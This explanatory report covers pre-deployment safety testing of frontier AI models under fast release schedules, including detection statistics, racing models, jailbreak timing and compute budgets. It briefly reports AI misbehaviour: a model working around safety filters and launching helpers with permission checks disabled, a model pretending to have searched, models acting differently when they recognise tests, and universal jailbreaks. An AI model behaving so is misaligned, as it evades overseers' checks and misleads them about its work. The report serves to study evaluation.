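# Fast release schedules and safety testing of frontier AI models: coding models, computer-using agents and video generators

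## How AI models are tested and released

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to users. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They study how the model behaves, for example whether it reports unfinished work as finished. They also try to get past its safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit harm. Most of this effort goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, built by companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies now release a major model every few weeks, and some of the testing can't start until the model is nearly finished.

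These systems reach the public as several types of product. Coding models write, repair and test software. They usually work inside a program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Antigravity, that lets them read files, run commands and try again after an error. Agents that operate computers and browsers look at a screen or web page, then click and type to complete a task for the user. Because they read whatever the page contains, they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys instructions it reads in a web page, file or message. Video generators turn a written description or a picture into a video clip, and the harm usually comes from what the clip shows, such as a faked scene with a real person in it.

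Developers increasingly sell coding and computer use in one model. In the first week of September 2026, Meta and Google each released a model and advertised it for both coding and agent work, while OpenAI stressed cybersecurity and computer operation in its GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

### From training to launch

Anthropic followed the usual steps when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It published the models with a system card of more than 200 pages (*System Card*, 2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results.

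A model first learns from a very large body of text (pretraining), and the developer then shapes it into an assistant (post-training). During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anthropic tests several of them, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, because a refusal gives little evidence of whether the model knows the answer. For Mythos 5.1, the people testing for biological and chemical risks mostly used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, while the automated tests for the more serious biological danger ran on the final version. Starting early gives the slow tests more time, but they then measure a slightly different model from the one on sale. Anthropic considers the earlier checkpoint representative. Mythos 5.1's training data extend to June 2026, so the company finished training and ran all its tests of the final version in at most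 thirteen weeks.

Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside organisations ran some. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on three sets of tasks related to AI research. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR called its assessment preliminary and based it mainly on this information from Anthropic.

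The developer then makes its decision under a safety framework, its written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help a person with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to make a new type. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold and applied the matching protections. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the higher one. Anthropic also concluded that the model could not replace its senior researchers, giving most weight to the experience of staff who had used the model in their daily work.

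No single test score settles such questions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the next version, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) described the procedure this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks the method mostly leads to good decisions. He agreed with Anthropic about biology but asked what result would have triggered the higher threshold, and he disputed the company's verdict on automated AI research. METR had noted that its work on Mythos 5.1 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold.

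Developers often release models in stages. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which permits more of that work. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A staged release lets a developer launch a model while still unsure whether a capability is safe for everyone to use, provided that the safeguards work.

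Monitoring continues after launch. On Fable 5.1, a detector screens all traffic for signs of cyber activity, and a second model reviews the suspicious part and can block it. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Monitoring also takes place before launch, while the developer's own staff use the model. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 at this stage working around safety filters and, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, starting helper programs with the permission checks switched off. This kind of evidence accumulates with use, so a fast release schedule leaves less of it. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat weaker evidence than the one for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. It did not think the difference significantly changed its overall confidence.

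### Kinds of test and how long they take

The quickest tests are automated question sets, in which a program puts fixed questions to the model and scores the answers. Comparing a new model with an older one this way takes days, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice among the industry body's members. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models reach the top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. On one set of virology questions, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against 0.221 for the average human expert and 0.59 for the previous Mythos. Such a result can show that the new model is about as good as the last one, but it can hardly show how close either is to being useful to a weapon-maker.

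In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal, and software checks whether it reached the goal. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 software flaws and allows up to six hours for each. Those attempts could take 217 days if run one after another. Testers can run them in parallel, so the total time depends largely on how much computing power they have and how long people need to read the records afterwards.

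In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make a model do things it should not. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 rated the help it gave on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so a small panel's findings can depend heavily on who is on it. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum estimated that checking a model near a threshold, with automated tests, manual tests and expert review, takes a few days to a couple of weeks from the arrival of the version to be tested. Surprising results add to that time. The Forum expected automation to shorten the work.

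Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps people. In the fullest form, novices attempt a simulated version of a dangerous project, some with the model and some without it. The Forum called such studies extremely resource-intensive and doubted that developers could run one for every model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a smaller exercise without a comparison group. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Recruiting them and grading their plans took additional time. Independent graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. The exercise for Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

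In safeguard tests, testers attack the filters around a model. Anthropic uses an AI model as one of its attackers, which may call the target up to 400 times and can return to an earlier point when a request fails. Outside firms also attack by hand. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent it more than 6,500 requests, and did not get a complete working attack from that model alone. Testers can run safeguard tests properly only once the safeguards are close to final, so these tests happen near the end of the schedule.

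Developers do not run every test on every model. Anthropic may skip high-effort work such as human trials when a model does not advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its risk assessment. The Forum also describes a lighter procedure for models that improve only slightly on their predecessors. When developers release small updates often, how much testing each model gets therefore depends heavily on an early judgement about whether it is only a small step.

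### How often developers release models

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) provides the most transparent count of major releases. It covers 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. It counts models from the same family released on the same day as one, and excludes video and image models.

| Average days between flagship releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
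|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| All seven developers together | 29 | 14 | 8 |

The median gap for all seven in 2026 was seven days. Segreto warns that much of the speed-up in the bottom row comes from more companies competing, and that Google's own gap widened in 2026. The count is also incomplete. Segreto lists no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, but *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), a review of early July by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

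Excluding point releases, such as an upgrade from version 5.1 to 5.2, gives longer gaps between releases. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves them out and counts six releases by Anthropic in the year to June 2026, five by OpenAI, four by Google, two by DeepSeek and none by Meta. Of the five companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up, apart from a late burst of releases by Google.

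AI developers release many models, but the total is no longer growing quickly. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically compiled report based on the public Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, lists 84 releases from ten developers in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 94 a year. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the investor Tunguz used Artificial Analysis's catalogue and found that major developers released about 20 models a month, with a flat trend since November 2025. Releases of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models have therefore accelerated much more than the industry's output as a whole.

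A figure that circulated widely in September 2026, a new model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, comes from an animation on the social network X. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) points out that the figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. The article counts eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Including at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers reduces the average gap to just over six days. The article does not define "flagship", and it puts Anthropic's average gap in the first half of 2026 at 46 days, while Segreto puts it at 29 for nearly the same period.

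The release dates of individual models are a better guide to the time available for testing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 57 and 60 days apart. Fable 5 appeared in June, and its two successors followed at intervals of roughly twelve and ten weeks. Each line of models thus gets a new version every two to three months, and the company maintains a monthly release schedule by running several lines at once. Its testers may have more than a month for each model, but they have to test several models at the same time.

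Developers also tend to release models within days of each other. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Three weeks later, xAI's Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 came out within two days. In November, Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th and GPT-6.2 Astra by the 17th, after OpenAI cancelled version 6.1. Gemini 4 Neon followed on the 18th and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the firm's general index and cost about 17% less per task. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement, also presented the model as offering frontier-level coding and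 analysis for less money. Many of the autumn's releases were similarly small improvements, though a model that improves only slightly in general ability could still improve more in a dangerous speciality.

Customers also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's usage has a half-life of about six weeks, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel. If a fault takes two months to find, many customers may by then have moved to a newer model that has had far less scrutiny.

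Sources disagree about what caused the faster pace. Segreto attributes part of it to companies' one-time switch from saving everything for an annual flagship to shipping smaller upgrades. 新智元 credits AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic wrote in September that it saw no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI, but by November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz cites that estimate against Anthropic's assessment.

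### What outsiders know of release plans

Developers seldom publish dated plans for new models, but they are more exact about withdrawals. OpenAI, for example, set 14 October 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.5, released in April, from ChatGPT and Codex. Outsiders depend on hints about launches. In late September, Mike Krieger of Anthropic said that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would come within weeks, and Artificial Analysis had tested Sonnet 5.5 by mid-November. *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google* (Parekh, 2026) described OpenAI as cautiously previewing Astra on 2 September, only a day before its release.

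Guesses based on such material can be wrong by weeks. 新智元 reported that Google had begun a large pretraining run for Gemini 4 in July, and that in late September most observers expected the model around the end of the year. By 18 November Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon and then Neon. Rivals seem to be better informed. Noah Faro of the financial start-up Farsight told CNBC, according to IT之家, that companies can see how much cloud computing capacity is still available because they all rent from a few suppliers, and that rumours spread quickly through the industry. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, thought it was no coincidence that the big developers had all released models in the same week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that everyone was speeding up and attributed part of the rush to people returning from summer holidays.

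## Why a shorter test can miss more

If a fault shows up once in every hundred runs, testers will almost certainly see it on the first day, so cutting the schedule from twenty days to five makes little difference. A shorter schedule does more harm when a fault is rare in testing but common enough to appear after launch, when a model may handle millions of tasks.

### The chance of finding a rare fault

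Suppose a fault occurs with probability p each time the model does a task. One test misses it with probability 1 − p. If n tests are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

After n runs with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. If p were as high as 3/n, n clean runs in a row would happen only about 5% of the time.

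The table applies both formulas to an invented example. The fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and the testers complete 600 runs a day.

| Testing time | Runs | Chance of seeing the fault | Upper limit on the rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 days | 12,000 | 70% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50 days | 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does treat twenty working days as the minimum for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

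After launch, a million tasks would produce about 100 occurrences of this fault. A clean five-day test can't rule out a rate ten times higher, which would mean 1,000 occurrences. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability to compare models. Its estimates depend on the definition of failure. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, a wider one adds cases where the model should have refused and didn't, and the widest adds gibberish.

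The length of a test matters most for moderately rare faults. At 600 runs a day, five days of testing give a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. For a fault that occurs once in a million tasks, even twenty days give only about a 1% chance. For faults between these rates, extra days can determine whether the developer finds the fault before its customers do.

### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

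Testers need many different tasks as well as many runs, because real test runs are seldom independent. Suppose the 12,000 runs consist of 120 different tasks, each repeated 100 times, and the fault depends entirely on the task. The repeats then add nothing, and the chance of finding a fault that affects one task in 10,000 falls from 70% to about 1%.

The probability of bad behaviour may also differ between testing and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked a model to sort records of its own work into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and running the same test for longer doesn't correct for that.

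To make testing more realistic, the researchers took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next response, and used another model to grade it. The new model classified these simulations as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

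A fault can also appear in a test and go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would identify a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, a sample of about 700,000 responses could reliably reveal only those that occur more than once in 35,000 responses. The 3/n rule, which requires a single sighting, would put the limit near one in 233,000. Williams and colleagues also warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The detection formula gives it a chance of just under 10% of appearing.

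Attackers make this problem worse because they search for faults and can try repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times each. Even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

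Testers can also search for failures, so a well-aimed short test can find more than the formula suggests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of templated school mathematics problems, found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures. Its method learns which inputs these are, samples them more heavily and then corrects its estimate of the failure rate for the uneven sampling. Ordinary red-teaming leaves out this correction. As Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, it shows where a model fails but not how often.

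### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can sometimes estimate the rate of a failure they have never observed. A question that produced a safe answer once may still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one, while another question may have a one-in-a-million chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability. Testers can measure it by asking the same question many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's probabilities for each word.

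The method takes the ten questions with the highest elicitation probabilities from a sample of 100 to 1,000. It converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of all questions that score at least ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores, then extend the line to a much larger n to forecast the highest elicitation probability likely to occur among, say, 90,000 user questions.

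To test the forecasts, the team had a model write many questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from small samples and compared the results with measurements of larger sets. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the average error was larger, equivalent to a factor of about 50, mostly on very small probabilities. The method underestimated the worst question 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model too early.

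Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The sample must resemble the questions users will ask, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. A forecast that depends on ten questions can change considerably with a different sample. The researchers also checked their forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, whereas a popular model answers billions of questions.

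Other methods make the failure more common, measure how often it then occurs, and use that to estimate its rate in the original model. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and in general they needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct counting.

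Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make a rare failure more common by reversing the effect of safety training. One of their models had learned to compare secret passwords without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, either before or after this training, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. Answering that by direct counting took several hundred thousand runs. With about 1,000 graded runs and some ungraded ones, their method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The tests involved short pieces of code, which are much simpler than the work of an agent that runs for hours.

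Limited access is another obstacle. Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs the model from before and after safety training, along with its full word probabilities, which a developer has but an external evaluator often lacks. Eshra and colleagues use only prompts and responses. They estimate how often a rare event happens by breaking it into a series of more common steps. For example, if one response in ten passes a first level of severity, and one in ten of those passes a second, then one in 100 passes both. They needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often a model writes at extreme length or repeats itself. However, the rate applies to artificial prompts that their method generates and does not predict how often real users will see the problem.

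All of these methods require testers to define the failure in advance and recognise it automatically. They can make a short test for a known danger much more informative, but they do little to reveal a danger nobody has thought of.

### What more computers can and can't speed up

More computing power shortens automated tests, but it does little to speed up recruiting experts, running human trials or interpreting surprising results. If testers find a fault, the developer also needs time to fix it and test the new version, because the fix may have failed or caused a different problem.

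Suppose a testing programme takes twenty days, twelve of them for automated work that a developer can speed up tenfold. The twelve days become 1.2, but the other eight remain, so the programme still takes 9.2 days. Unlimited computing power would reduce it only to eight. If the launch is five days away, the testers have to drop at least three days of the slower work, which includes expert judgement and human trials that a question set can't replace.

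This calculation assumes that testers do the tasks one after another. They can save time by running a human trial alongside the automated tests, and by recruiting experts or building new tests before the model is ready. But they can't retest a repair until the developer has made it, and they often design a follow-up test only after an earlier one produces a strange result.

Charnock and colleagues describe the same problem for external evaluators. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, using existing question sets and basic attacks. The evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, rerun tests that broke or build the tools that let a model show its full ability. This argument depends on the number of staff staying the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. A larger team could make up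 some of the lost time, though newcomers would need time to learn the tests.

### Testing an early version or the final one

Testers can gain time by starting on a checkpoint, as Anthropic did with much of its biological and chemical testing of Mythos 5.1. In the earlier example, suppose testers spend fifteen days on a checkpoint and the last five on the final version. They have a 70% chance of finding a fault that is equally common in both. If the last stage of training introduced the fault, only the final five days count, and the chance falls to 26%. They would have no chance of finding such a fault if they spent all twenty days on the checkpoint.

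Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over twenty working days that test results no longer apply to the version on sale. Rates of harmful output can differ widely between related models. In OpenAI data reported by Williams and colleagues, hateful content rose from 11.4 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5 to 38.0 in GPT-5.1, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7. Two checkpoints of one model would usually differ less than two separate releases.

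Developers can repeat automated tests on the final version with little effort to see whether the scores have changed. Human trials are hard to repeat, so developers have to choose one version of the model for them. An early checkpoint suits slow tests of knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining, but safeguard tests have to wait for a later version.

### A model of developers racing

A developer that understands these risks may still cut testing short because a rival is close behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analysed this pressure with a simple mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability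 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

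Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

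In these examples, danger increases with more teams, more enmity and, to the authors' surprise, more information. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In every case, danger falls as μ, the weight of capability relative to risk-taking, increases.

The percentages are not forecasts for real companies. The model contains one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, while real developers release AI models every few weeks and can recover from coming second. It leaves out customers who pay for reliability, and regulators and courts that punish carelessness. It also treats all precautions as a single number, so it can't show whether a team would drop human trials or automated tests first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts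 all firms equally. If a bad launch mainly hurt the company responsible, a team would have less to fear from a rival's recklessness and might be more willing to wait.

The teams choose only once, so they also can't respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the profit from going further alone. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In these models, information about a rival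 often helps because a firm can match the other's restraint, but *Racing to Ruin* also finds that faster news can sometimes tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players chose the unsafe option more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. The researchers had not planned to test these two patterns, and a short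 game can't reproduce the decisions of a large company. If developers react similarly, however, how long they test may depend more on a rival's launch than on their own estimate of the danger.

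## Measurements of what extra testing effort finds

How much developers lose by cutting a safety test short depends on what the remaining days would have found. The cleanest way to measure this would be a trial that randomly assigns each new model a short or long safety test before release, but nobody appears to have run one. Developers would have to give up control of their launch dates, and the seven companies in Segreto's count, which together release one flagship every eight days, would supply only about 45 cases a year.

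Researchers have varied the effort they put into testing a given model, allowing more computing power, better tools or more hours of an expert's time, and recorded how the result changes. These experiments can show how far a limited test understates what a model can do, but not how often the extra knowledge would have changed a developer's decision to launch or prevented harm afterwards.

### Expert hours against safeguards

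The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. This is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

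Better safeguards therefore make short tests less informative. An hour of testing would have found the first system's weakness but missed the second's. But AISI also found that simple, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, so the time a tester needs varies greatly between products.

In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The attack worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final result, so outsiders did not learn whether the finished product still had this serious weakness.

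The six-hour result was for cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that safeguards have stopped improving since the seven-hour biological test. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without producing a complete working attack, which suggests that some safeguards now withstand more than a week of expert work, though a different team might have succeeded in that time. Automation could also make expert hours a poorer measure of security. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

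### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an agent may read and write while it works on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when testers raise that limit. They tested six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of the attempts, it learned whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other five it did not. It could keep submitting new answers until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself.

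| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Increase | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 points |
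| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 points |

The software scores barely moved, partly because the usual limits were already high. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's mid-2026 summary of this and related work, reports that an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, even a 625-fold increase made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, and both of the large gains varied widely.

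The researchers calculated the scores for smaller limits from the same long runs, by counting the tasks a model had solved by each limit. They also gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct, even when it had no way to check which one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The higher scores are therefore closest to real ability on tasks where the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

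Breaking into a computer is work of that kind, and a larger token budget improves results substantially in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed data from ten models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed the models to solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

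AISI also expresses the difference as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At 80% reliability, the best models of spring 2026 had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about fourteen hours with 50 million. Two competent testers could thus report horizons that differ by a factor of seven because they chose different token limits.

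Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. A developer that gives each release the same low-budget test may therefore underestimate how much the model improved on the last one. If the developer uses that test to decide whether a release is only a small improvement, it may skip the slower tests that would have corrected the mistake.

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, a trivial sum for a large developer. Beyond the token limit, the cost rises quickly because each further gain of the same size requires doubling the tokens.

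METR's software tests are a counterexample. In February, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 32 million tokens instead of the usual 8 million, and the measured time horizon barely changed. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings apply to all software work. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is good enough where a larger budget makes no difference, but that a measure has to account for the budget where scores keep rising. Testers have to try a larger budget at least once to find out which case applies.

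### Better prompts and tools

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives it instructions and tools and passes the results back to it. AISI's 2025 report describes two weeks of concentrated work on one leading model's scaffold, which raised the model's success rate on AISI's cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to solve a quarter of the tasks. A tester with one week of access to a new model could not repeat this work, but could reuse a scaffold built for an earlier model, which might not suit the new one.

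In an early experiment of this type, METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The raw model, fresh from pretraining, succeeded on 5% of them, and the model succeeded on 30% after OpenAI's post-training. METR's own work on prompts, tools and a second model to choose among possible actions raised the success rate to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. Testers in a hurry can therefore greatly underestimate a finished model if they test a checkpoint from before post-training or use a poor scaffold.

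More recent comparisons found smaller differences between scaffolds. METR's February 2026 study tested whether the developers' own coding programs get better results than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR recalculated the comparison on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of them, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. METR noted that its versions of both programs were rough and that the developers had designed the programs for use with a human present. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

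On a public software benchmark, AISI also found that the advantage of specialised scaffolds peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then narrowed. It could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or whether the benchmark had become too easy to show the difference. Its own ten-point gain on cybersecurity tasks favours the second explanation, at least for difficult work outside ordinary programming.

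### Why harder tests cost more

METR's standard evaluation, which estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, typically takes at least one to two weeks. The staff first learn how the new model behaves and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each of the main tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the runs should take about a day in theory, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

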